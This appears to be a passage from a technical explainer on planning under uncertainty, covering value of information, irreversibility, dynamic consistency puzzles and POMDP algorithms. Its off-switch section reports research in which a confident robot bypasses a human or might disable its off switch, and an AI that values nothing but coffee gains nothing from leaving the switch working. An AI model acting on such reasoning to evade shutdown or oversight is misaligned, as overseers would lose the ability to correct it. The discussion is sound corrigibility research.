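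Kaelbling and colleagues explain the value of evidence with a graph. In the tiger problem, the expected utility of each policy tree is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the tiger is on the left. The value of a belief is the height of the highest line at that point. For the last step, this value is flat at −1 between 10% and 90% and rises to 10 at either end. One report moves the agent from 50% to 15% or 85%, which is still on the flat part. Two matching reports move it to 3% or 97%, where the value is 6.7. Because the highest of several straight lines can bend only upwards, spreading the agent's belief towards the ends can never lower its average value, which is Good's theorem again.

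### Exploring when the rules are unknown

An agent that doesn't know how its environment works can treat the unknown rules as part of the hidden state. Trying something new then has a value of information, like any other observation. Suppose a familiar café is worth 6 points a visit, and a new one is worth 10 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise. One visit is enough to find out which. The new café is worth only 4.4 points on average, so trying it loses an average of 1.6 points on the first visit. But it also has a 30% chance of adding 4 points to every later visit, an average gain of 1.2 points per visit. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only for someone with at least three visits left, including the first.

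This calculation becomes impractical when there are many unknown rules and each trial gives only weak evidence. Common shortcuts are to act at random occasionally or to add a bonus to the estimates of unfamiliar options. With a bonus of 2 points, the new café would score 6.4 and the agent would try it. A bonus is the opposite of the penalty for uncertainty that kept the delivery robot off the frozen lake. An agent that always applies the penalty may never find a better café. But always applying the bonus may lead an agent to drive onto the ice, so bonuses make more sense when the agent can recover from a bad choice.

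### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Economists study the same problem in decisions about land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, considers a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose clearing is irreversible and farmland is worth 60 in each of two periods. The uncleared forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, there is a 40% chance that researchers find valuable genetic material there, which would make the forest worth 200. Otherwise, it is worth 10.

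| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Commit to preserving it | 20 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 10 = 106 |
| Wait for the research, then decide | 20 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60 = 136 |

A government that compared only the two permanent choices would clear the forest. But waiting is worth 16 more than clearing. This difference is the quasi-option value, which Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced in 1974. It depends on both learning and irreversibility. Without the research, the government should clear the forest now. If the government could restore the forest instantly and at no cost, it should also clear now, then restore the forest if the research succeeds, for an expected value of 176.

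Keeping options open sometimes requires acting. Delaying action on climate change avoids spending that can't be recovered, but it allows irreversible warming. There is little evidence on how large quasi-option values usually are. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option values mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvements.

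### The off-switch game

An agent can also be unsure how desirable an outcome is and learn this from a person's choice. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this in an assistance game where a robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good and will veto a bad one, proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 points by leaving the off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's result, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random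 half the time, the robot would learn nothing from it, and leaving it working would reduce the expected utility from 2 to 1.

The human may make mistakes. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good and *q* the probability that the human judges it correctly. Proposing the action is worth 10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to 10(p + q − 1), while acting immediately is worth 10(2p − 1). If *p* is above one half, proposing is better only when *q* is greater than *p*. A robot that is 60% sure should defer to a human who is right 85% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure should not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

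Even with a perfect human, the benefit of deferring is only 10(1 − p). It falls from 4 points at 60% confidence to 0.1 at 99%, and to nothing when the robot is certain. Any small penalty for asking would then make the robot go ahead. Going ahead is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that a robot with a good model of a fallible human's preferences can serve that human better by sometimes disobeying. But a robot that has searched through many actions is likely to overestimate the one it picks, so it may be most overconfident about the action the human needs to veto.

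Making the robot permanently unsure is a poor solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating its uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that if the robot can learn about the human's preferences in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather that evidence and then decide for itself. This could work well if its model includes the human's true preferences. Otherwise, it may become certain of something false and have no further reason to defer.

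The human may also lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system obtains code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
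|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. The AI does better, averaging 1.75 points, if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Under the best policy, the AI therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. If the AI could tell the human which code it had, the human could make every decision and average 2 points. However, Garber and colleagues prove that allowing limited communication or giving the human more information can make the AI defer less under the best policy.

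Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adds that an AI system might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn people's actual preferences. The first possibility matters because the argument for deferring depends on premises like those of Good's theorem.

The game also assumes that the robot already wants what the human wants, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes achieving this as a difficult open problem. If a robot wants only to make as much coffee as possible, a veto gives it no information about how much coffee it will make, so it gains nothing by leaving its off switch working. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Thornley that doesn't rely on uncertainty about goals. Thornley would design agents with no preference between shorter and longer courses of events, so that they would have no reason to resist being switched off.

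## Choosing a whole policy or choosing each act

An agent that follows the expected-utility rule compares whole policies, but it carries out a policy one act at a time. It could instead pick the best act each time it has to choose. In a POMDP, the two methods lead to the same behaviour.

### Bellman's principle

This follows from what Bellman called the principle of optimality. Whatever the starting state and the first decision, the remaining decisions of a best policy must form a best policy for the state that results. Otherwise, the agent could improve the whole policy by replacing them with better ones.

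This lets an agent work backwards from the last step. Let Vₙ(b) be the value of the best policy from belief *b* with *n* steps left, with V₀ equal to 0. Then

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ρ(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | a, b) Vₙ₋₁(bₒ)]

In Bellman's example of two gold mines, an agent with time for two digs works out the last one first. If the machine has survived a dig in Anaconda, a last dig yields 27 kilograms on average in Bonanza and 15 in Anaconda. If it has survived a dig in Bonanza, a last dig yields 30 in Anaconda and 13.5 in Bonanza. If the agent chooses the better last dig in each case, starting in Bonanza yields an average total of 54 kilograms, and starting in Anaconda yields 43.5.

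The agent therefore starts in Bonanza. If the machine survives, the agent can forget its plan and work out which mine is better now, and it will still choose Anaconda. The best act at each point is the one that gives the best overall result when followed by the best later acts, even if another act might have a higher immediate yield.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, at every point it might reach, it still thinks the rest of its policy is best. This is guaranteed if four premises hold:

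1. The agent's preferences between outcomes do not change.
2. It maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem.
3. It does not forget what it has observed and done.
4. The environment responds only to its acts, and not to the policy behind them.

If any of these premises fails, the agent may want to abandon a policy that was best when it started.

### Preferences that change

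In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Suppose that before the voyage he values hearing the song and sailing home at 10, taking a route that avoids the Sirens at 8, and steering towards them at −100. Once he hears the song, he will want to steer towards the Sirens more than anything else.

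The economist Robert Strotz used Ulysses's order as an epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), which showed that ordinary impatience can cause the same conflict. Suppose a person can have 10 points on day 10 or 15 points on day 11, and divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0, the rewards are worth 10 / 11 = 0.91 and 15 / 12 = 1.25, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10, they are worth 10 / 1 = 10 and 15 / 2 = 7.5, so the person takes the smaller one.

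If the person discounted at a constant rate, the ratio between the two values would be the same every day, so the ranking could never change. Strotz proved that no other way of discounting by delay guarantees this. Giving extra weight to a particular date doesn't make the ranking change either, since someone who especially values champagne on their birthday will value it just as much when the day comes.

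According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experiments suggest that people and other animals often reverse their preferences as a small reward gets closer. Some people arrange their affairs to prevent this. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner.

### Unknown probabilities

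An agent that dislikes unknown probabilities can reverse its plan even if its preferences between outcomes stay the same. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) gives an example similar to Ellsberg's urn. A ball is red with probability ⅓, blue with an unknown probability between ⅙ and ½, and otherwise green. The agent can bet on "red or green" or on "blue or green", and judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning.

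| Bet | Lowest chance before the draw | Lowest chance after learning that the ball is not green |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | ½ | ⅖ |
| Blue or green | ⅔ | ⅓ |

Before the draw, the agent prefers betting on blue or green to betting on red or green, because blue and green together have a known probability of ⅔. If it then learns that the ball is not green, its bet can win only on blue, whose probability is uncertain, so it prefers to switch to red. An agent that follows both preferences wins if the ball is red or green, exactly as it would have with the bet it rejected.

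Hill (2020) argues that the standard definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken and that a better one would remove the conflict. An agent that maximised expected utility with a single probability distribution would not face this conflict, because learning that the ball was not green would never change which bet it preferred.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known example of a forgetful agent. A driver leaves a bar and joins a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Continuing past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one.

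The driver can choose only one probability *p* of continuing, which applies at both junctions. They get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Expected utility is highest, at 4/3, when *p* is ⅔. Always continuing gives 1, and always exiting gives 0. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that choosing at random can beat every fixed rule only if an agent may return to the same situation without knowing it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that, in general, finding a forgetful agent's best policy amounts to maximizing a polynomial, as it does here.

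Now suppose the driver reaches a junction. Under the best policy, every journey reaches the first junction and two thirds reach the second, so the driver thinks the chance of being at the first is 1 / (1 + ⅔) = 0.6. If they continue with probability *p* from now on, they expect

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

This is highest when *p* is ⅓, at 1.8, compared with 1.6 if *p* stays at ⅔. The driver knew they would reach a junction and still has the same preferences, yet apparently they should change their policy. But a driver who continued with probability ⅓ at every junction would average only 1.

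Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because a driver at one junction decides only what to do there and has to take what happens at the other junction as given. Suppose the driver would continue with probability ⅔ at the other junction. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the policy.

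In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver should think a change of mind at one junction would not be repeated at the other, which looks the same. A driver who cannot choose at random faces a further difficulty. If they would continue at the other junction, they are equally likely to be at either one, and exiting is worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. If they would exit at the other junction, they must now be at the first, so they should continue. The driver therefore has reason to depart from either fixed rule, although always continuing is clearly better in advance than always exiting.

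In the blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai lists this among the disadvantages of Aumann and colleagues' test and asks why the driver should not simply remember or recalculate the best advance policy. A reader commented that the original calculation is wrong because the figure of 0.6 itself depends on *p*. Correcting for this changes the answer from ⅓ to about 0.53, which is still too low because the calculation counts a journey once for every junction it passes and so gives long journeys double weight. The driver wants to do well on the average journey, and for that *p* should be ⅔. Piccione and Rubinstein remain unsure how to resolve the paradox, but they agree that committing to the advance policy is the right rule.

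### Environments that predict the policy

The fourth premise fails if something in the environment can predict what the agent would do. In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent has to decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

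After tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, so an agent that considers that case by itself will refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Bellman's method fails here because the reward after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. A policy of paying is better in advance as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

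Wei Dai's updateless decision theory recommends paying. An updateless agent works out which policy was best from its starting point and does what that policy prescribes for its present situation. It doesn't use what it has learned since to re-evaluate its policies, but it can still respond to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different acts after different observations. In the driver's case, it continues with probability ⅔ without having to estimate how likely it is to be at each junction. Wei Dai admits that ignoring this likelihood is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

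A common objection to paying is that the agent knows the coin landed tails, so it is giving up $100 for a prize it can no longer win. Defenders reply that agents with a policy of paying do better on average, and that any agent able to rewrite its own program before the toss would make itself pay. But this shows only that it is good to have become such an agent. Critics can accept that and still deny that an agent that never became one should pay now.

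The updateless answer also depends on beliefs that the agent may since have rejected. Suppose the agent initially thought it was equally likely to meet the first predictor or a second one, which gives $10,000 after heads to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. In advance, refusing has an expected value of $2,500 and paying has an expected value of $2,475. An updateless agent would therefore refuse, even after learning that it had met the first predictor and that the second was not there.

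### Reconsider, plan around it, or stick to it

An agent whose later choices may conflict with its original policy can respond in three ways. At each point, a naive agent chooses the policy that looks best and assumes it will carry that policy out. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the best act given that prediction. A resolute agent chooses a policy at the start and sticks to it.

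| | Ulysses | The urn | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sails past the Sirens untied and steers towards them: −100 | Bets on blue or green, then switches to red | Refuses to pay |
| Sophisticated | Avoids the Sirens: 8. Or has himself tied up: 9, if the ropes reduce his utility by 1 | Will give up something to prevent itself from switching | Refuses, unless it has bound itself before the toss |
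| Resolute | Sails past untied and keeps going: 10 | Keeps its bet on blue or green | Pays |

The one good argument for naive agents is that, as Strotz says, it is not rational to obey a plan just because it used to be the best one. A person whose tastes have changed may have no reason to serve the old ones. This justifies reconsidering a plan, but not failing to foresee that you will. A naive Ulysses sets a course that depends on his ignoring the Sirens' song, although he could have known that he would not ignore it. Naive agents can also lose money for certain, like Buchak's cautious person, who pays to exchange a lottery and then pays again to exchange it back.

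A sophisticated agent avoids this mistake by rejecting any plan it would not carry out. Strotz calls this consistent planning and contrasts it with precommitment, which means removing later options or penalizing them. Precommitment usually does better, but the person may need those options if circumstances change. Without ropes, a sophisticated Ulysses has to avoid the Sirens. He gets 8 instead of 10, even though both before and during the song he would rather hear it and sail home than never hear it.

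The economist Peter Hammond's argument suggests that many agents should not have such conflicts. In a passage that McClennen quotes in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Hammond says that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to what happens as a result of the agent's choices. It should make no difference whether the agent chooses its bet before or after learning the ball is not green. Hammond also holds that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, so once the agent knows the ball is not green, what it would have won on green should not matter.

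Together, these two principles imply the independence condition. If neither bet paid out on green, the lowest chance of winning would be ⅓ for red and ⅙ for blue, so the agent would bet on red in advance. When both bets pay out on green, it bets on blue or green. But after learning that the ball is not green, it faces the same choice in both cases, so by Hammond's principles it should have made the same choice in advance too. Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) presents this approach as a way to avoid results that an agent can foresee regretting.

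The philosopher Edward McClennen accepts that an agent should carry out its best advance plan, but denies that it should consider only what can still happen. A resolute agent treats having adopted a plan as a reason to follow it, so it can dislike unknown probabilities without reversing its bets. Etchart (2002) suggests also judging theories that depart from expected utility by whether people are psychologically able to follow them and can manage the calculations. Resolute choice may be hard to follow because the later self has to act against its own preferences.

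According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen holds that the later self has an incentive to cooperate when resolute choice gives the best result for the earlier and later selves together. Ulysses hears the Sirens' song only because his earlier self trusted him to sail on. But once he hears it, sailing on cannot make that trust any more justified. He might be glad to be a person who keeps resolutions and still prefer to break this one.

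In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay a person $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. They would receive the money before it was time to drink, and would keep it whether or not they drank. A sophisticated person predicts that they will not drink, so they cannot form the intention and do not get the money. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier say that a rational person would form the intention and then drink. In their view, an agent should follow whichever way of deliberating serves it best, even if some of the resulting acts do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find it absurd to drink the toxin after receiving the money.

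The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a more limited form of resoluteness, in which an agent asks whether it would later regret abandoning its plan. Someone saving for retirement would regret spending the money, so they should keep saving, but someone who has received the million would hardly regret skipping the toxin. By the same test, an agent that has seen the coin land tails has no reason to pay the predictor.

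Resoluteness is much less demanding when an agent does not strictly prefer to depart from its plan. Assuming they follow the policy at the other junction, the absent-minded driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so they can keep to the policy without acting against their preferences. The same is true of an agent that cannot rank two options. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Abraham cannot rank obeying God's command to sacrifice his son Isaac against saving him. He sets out to obey, then turns back at the foot of the mountain. Each choice is permissible by itself, but together they leave him worse off than if he had never set out, because he has damaged Isaac's trust. He would have avoided this by sticking to either plan.

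An agent such as the five-node controller for the tiger problem needs no motivation to follow its policy. The designer chooses the whole policy in advance, and the controller follows its arrows without comparing alternatives. It will therefore carry out the policy, good or bad, even when a person would be tempted to abandon it.

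## How hard it is to compute a good policy

The five-node controller does almost no calculation while it acts, but someone must first find its policy among many candidates. The tiger problem has 3⁷ = 2,187 three-step policy trees. A four-step tree has 15 places for an action instead of seven, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. For ten steps, the number is about 10⁴⁸⁸.

Bellman's recursion avoids comparing all the trees, because every branch of a best tree must itself be a best tree for the belief it starts from. Five of the 27 two-step trees are enough to include a best one for every belief the agent could have. A three-step tree needs only these five as branches, which leaves 3 × 5² = 75 candidates instead of 2,187. Seven of those 75 are enough to include a best three-step tree for every belief, so there are 3 × 7² = 147 four-step candidates instead of 14 million.

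The numbers stay this small because the agent can hear only two sounds. A tree needs a branch for every possible observation, so with A actions, B useful branches and O possible observations, there are A × Bᴼ candidates. If the agent could hear ten sounds, three actions and five useful branches would give 3 × 5¹⁰ candidates, or about 29 million, for a single extra step. In *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, Ross, Pineau and colleagues identify this growth as the main problem with exact methods.

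### Exact solutions

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Planning problem | Result | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the state | P-complete | The time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size |
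| Hidden state, no observations, finite horizon | NP-complete | A good plan is easy to check, but finding one may take exponentially long |
| Hidden state, some observations, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | A modest amount of memory is enough, but the time may grow exponentially, and even checking a policy may be hard |
| Hidden state, endless horizon | Undecidable | No program can tell, for every problem, whether some policy does better than a given threshold |

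Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the first three results. When the agent sees the state, a program can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it considers every action in every state and averages over the states that might follow. With 100 states, 100 actions and 100 steps, this takes about 100⁴ = 100 million operations, which a modern computer can do easily. But Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, point out that large problems can still take a long time to solve in practice.

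When the state is hidden, the best action may depend on the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Planning with hidden states is PSPACE-hard, and PSPACE contains every problem in NP, so a fast method for such planning would also give a fast method for every NP problem. Few computer scientists expect one to exist. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, even with unlimited calculation in advance, an agent with limited memory most likely can't always work out its best action quickly. Jonsson and Bäckström's result about universal plans, described earlier, is similar.

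Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved the last result. They started from a machine that reads a string of symbols and moves at random between states after each one. Earlier work had shown that no program can tell, for every such machine and threshold, whether some string makes the machine accept with probability above the threshold. If each symbol stands for an action and the agent observes nothing, choosing a string is the same as choosing a plan.

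The 2003 version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, specifies that the horizon must be endless or have no fixed limit, and that the agent must have only probabilistic information about the state. The result then holds whether the agent adds up its rewards with or without discounting, averages them per step, or tries to avoid certain states. Without discounting, even finding an approximate answer is undecidable.

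An agent that discounts can still get as close as it likes to the best value. If γ is 0.95 and every reward is between −100 and 100 points, the rewards after the first 238 steps change the total by at most 0.01 points, so the agent can ignore them and solve a finite problem. But this may not show whether the best value is above a threshold, because the two could differ by less than any margin the agent has tried.

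### Settling for less than the best

Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't remove the difficulty. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites proofs that getting within a fixed margin of the best value is also PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that no efficient algorithm can guarantee near-optimal performance unless some complexity classes that appear different turn out to be the same.

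Considering only small policies makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, calculating the value of a single small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Finding the best small policy is harder. Finding even the best policy that responds only to the latest observation is NP-hard.

These are all worst-case results. They show that any fast method must fail on some problems, but not that it will fail on a particular problem or on most of the problems people want to solve. Kaelbling and colleagues solved the endless tiger problem to the limit of their program's precision, although no program can settle every endless problem. Golowich and colleagues point out that the hard examples in the simpler of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's proofs give the agent no observations, and a robot with a camera is much better off than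 that.

### Why informative observations help

Golowich and colleagues therefore assume that every observation is at least somewhat informative. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each state. The distance between their predictions is the same sum taken over observations. A problem is observable if, for any two beliefs, the second distance is at least κ times the first, where κ is a fixed number above zero. For example, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a κ of ½.

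In an observable problem, old information soon stops mattering. Suppose one agent has the correct belief and another starts by treating all S states as equally likely. If both then see the same observations, the average difference between their beliefs after *t* steps is at most (1 − κ⁴)ᵗ S. A planner can therefore consider only recent history and still get close to the best value.

The resulting method takes quasipolynomial time, meaning it grows roughly like *n* to the power of log *n*. If *n* is 1,000, *n*³ is a billion, *n* to the power of log₂ *n* is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Golowich and colleagues also prove that, if certain logic puzzles take exponential time, no method can do much better on all observable problems.

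This is a large theoretical improvement, but the guarantee is too weak to be much use in practice. With 1,000 states and a κ of ½, it takes about 180 steps to guarantee an average difference of at most 0.01. With two actions and two observations, there are about 10¹⁰⁸ histories of that length.

Many simple problems also fail the condition. In the four-cell corridor described earlier, the agent recognises only the goal, so it expects the same observation whether it is certain it is in cell 1 or certain it is in cell 4. The tiger problem fails because the agent learns nothing from what it hears after opening a door.

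Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, proposed a weaker condition. A problem is decodable if an agent can guess the state from the latest observation alone and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the corridor, an agent that doesn't see the goal can pick one of the other three cells at random, so ρ is ⅓.

If the agent guesses at every step, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is at most (⅔)¹⁰, or 1.7%. If it knew when it had last guessed correctly, it could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. It doesn't know this, so the planner uses a probability distribution over how long ago that was, together with the recent history. For any fixed ρ, this method also gives near-optimal planning in quasipolynomial time.

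Every observable problem is decodable, but some decodable problems are not observable. Decodability is also easier to check, because a program can find the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best κ is NP-hard. The exponent in the time limit is proportional to 1/ρ. With 1,000 states and useless observations, an agent that guesses at random is right one time in 1,000, so ρ is 1/1,000 and the exponent is 1,000 times as large as when the agent can see the state.

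### Looking a few steps ahead

Most practical planners use approximations. One is to look a fixed number of steps ahead from the current belief, take the best first action, observe, and repeat. When looking ahead, the agent considers how it could respond to each possible observation, unlike an agent that repeatedly makes fixed plans.

The agent needs to consider only beliefs it could reach from its current one, but their number grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so each extra step multiplies the number of branches by six, and ten steps give about 60 million. A planner can skip some branches by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action. In an example from Ross and colleagues, one action is worth at least 13.7 and another at most 11.5, so the planner can ignore every branch that follows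 from the second action.

The agent also needs an estimate of what happens beyond the last step it considers. If that estimate is wrong by at most 10 points and γ is 0.95, looking 10 steps ahead reduces the largest possible error to about 6 points, and looking 45 steps ahead reduces it to about 1 point.

An agent that looks too few steps ahead can put off a good action forever. Suppose the tiger problem continues indefinitely without discounting, and the agent always counts only the rewards from its next two steps. Once one side leads by three reports, opening a door now and then listening has the same value as listening now and then opening a door. If the agent breaks the tie by listening, it will face the same tie at the next step and may never open a door. An agent that looks four steps ahead avoids this because it sees that opening a door now leaves enough time to win another prize. It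 opens a door at a lead of two, as the five-node controller does.

### Assuming that everything will soon be visible

A much faster approximation, called QMDP, assumes that the agent will see the state after its next action. The planner first solves the problem as if the state were always visible, which gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action *a* in state *s* and acting perfectly afterwards. The planner then chooses the action with the highest average value, Σ b(s) Q(s, a), where b(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state *s*.

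In the standard tiger problem, this works surprisingly well. The agent expects to know where the tiger is after its next action, so it listens, which is the only safe action. It opens a door once it is more than 90% sure, which again means a lead of two reports. But if it could also wait without losing a point, it would wait instead of listening, because it would expect to know where the tiger is either way. It would then wait forever, since waiting doesn't reveal the tiger. An agent that uses this approximation never sees any benefit in gathering information, because it expects to get the information anyway.

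The approximation can be reasonable when the agent learns what it needs without having to act to gather information. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for self-driving cars. The planner samples 64 possible futures, each with a fixed path for every other road user. It looks eight seconds ahead and chooses among nine two-second manoeuvres, such as changing lanes. Because the planner assumes that no uncertainty about the future will remain after the first manoeuvre, the processor can search all the futures separately and in parallel.

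The new planner took 9 to 14 milliseconds per decision. On the hardest set of simulated traffic scenes, with other vehicles reacting to the car, it scored 84.2 out of 100. HyP-DESPOT, a planner that doesn't make this assumption, scored 82.8 and took 259 milliseconds. These times leave out perception and prediction. The new planner took 65 milliseconds with prediction included.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their planner can't fully account for actions taken to gather information. For example, it would assign no extra value to edging forward to look past a parked van. They partly fixed this by adding a reward for reducing uncertainty. They tested the change on RockSample, in which a robot uses an unreliable sensor to find out which rocks are worth collecting. With 15 rocks on a 15-by-15 grid, their planner scored 16.8 and took 4.2 milliseconds per decision, while an established planner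 called DESPOT scored 13.4 and took 661 milliseconds.

### Planning only for sampled beliefs

Exact planning is slow partly because it has to find the best policy tree for every possible belief. Point-based methods instead simulate the agent acting, save some of the beliefs it reaches, and keep at most one tree for each saved belief. Each round then takes polynomial time, and sampling more beliefs can improve the results.

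The method can miss a good policy if the sample omits a belief that the policy depends on. Suppose the planner samples only the beliefs that the tiger is on the left with probability 15%, 50% or 85%. For the last step, listening is best at all three, so the planner discards the option of opening a door. It then works backwards with listening as the only last step, so the best three-step policy it finds is to listen three times, worth −3 points. If it also samples 3% and 97%, it keeps the option of opening either door and finds the best policy, worth 2.72 points.

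These methods usually compute a policy before the agent starts acting. According to Ross and colleagues, this often takes more than an hour for large problems, and a small change in the environment means starting again. They suggest computing a rough policy in advance, then running a short search while the agent acts and using the rough policy's values as estimates where the search stops.

### Monte Carlo tree search

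POMCP, introduced by Silver and Veness (2010) in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, builds a search tree from simulated courses of events. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and produces a next state, an observation and a reward. The tree has a node for each history it has explored. For each history *h* and action *a*, the planner stores the number of times it has tried the action, N(h, a), and the average total reward that followed, V(h, a). Within the tree, it chooses the action with the highest value of

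V(h, a) + c √(ln N(h) / N(h, a))

Here N(h) is the number of times it has chosen an action after that history. The second term is a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and the constant *c* scales the bonus.

Suppose the tiger problem ends when the agent opens a door, there is no discounting, and *c* is 40. After 20 simulations from even odds, the planner might have these figures:

| First action | Times tried | Average total reward | Bonus | Sum |
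|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | 12 | −28 | 20.0 | −8.0 |
| Open left | 4 | −45 | 34.6 | −10.4 |
| Open right | 4 | −45 | 34.6 | −10.4 |

For the next simulation, the planner draws a state from its belief, and the tiger is on the left. Listening has the highest sum, so the simulated agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The tree already has a node for this history, where the planner has tried listening only once, for a total of 9 points. The agent listens again by the same rule, and again hears the tiger on the left.

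The history with two reports on the left is not yet in the tree, so the planner adds a node for it and finishes the simulation with random actions. The first random action opens the left door, which loses 100 points. The planner then goes back up the tree and updates its averages. The total from the second listen onwards is −101, which lowers the average for that listen from 9 to −46. The total from the first listen onwards is −102, which lowers its average from −28 to about −33.7. The sums for opening a door are now higher than the sum for listening, so the next simulation will try a door first.

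Listening first is worth 5.2 points if the agent acts well afterwards. The planner's estimate is much lower because most of its simulations ended with poor or random choices, such as opening the left door after hearing the tiger there twice. With more simulations, the tree replaces more of the random actions with good ones. Silver and Veness prove that the estimates approach the correct values if the belief is correct and *c* is suitable. But if the planner has to act early, it can badly underestimate an action that is valuable only when followed by a long series of good choices.

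When it stops searching, the planner takes the action with the highest average, without the bonus. It then keeps the part of the tree that follows from the real action and observation, and discards the rest. Its belief is a collection of sampled states, which it updates by simulating the real action from these states and keeping only the results that produce the real observation. An observation with a probability of one in a million would take about a million simulations for each state kept. The collection can also lose variety over time and no longer include the true state, so Silver and Veness suggest adding random variation to the samples.

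Continuous observations, such as a distance measured to many decimal places, also make planning harder because two simulations hardly ever produce the same history. The tree therefore can't combine results from several simulations beyond the first action. *VOiLA* (2026) reports that later planners, such as POMCPOW, handle this with progressive widening, which limits how many observations the tree can branch on and raises the limit as the number of simulations grows.

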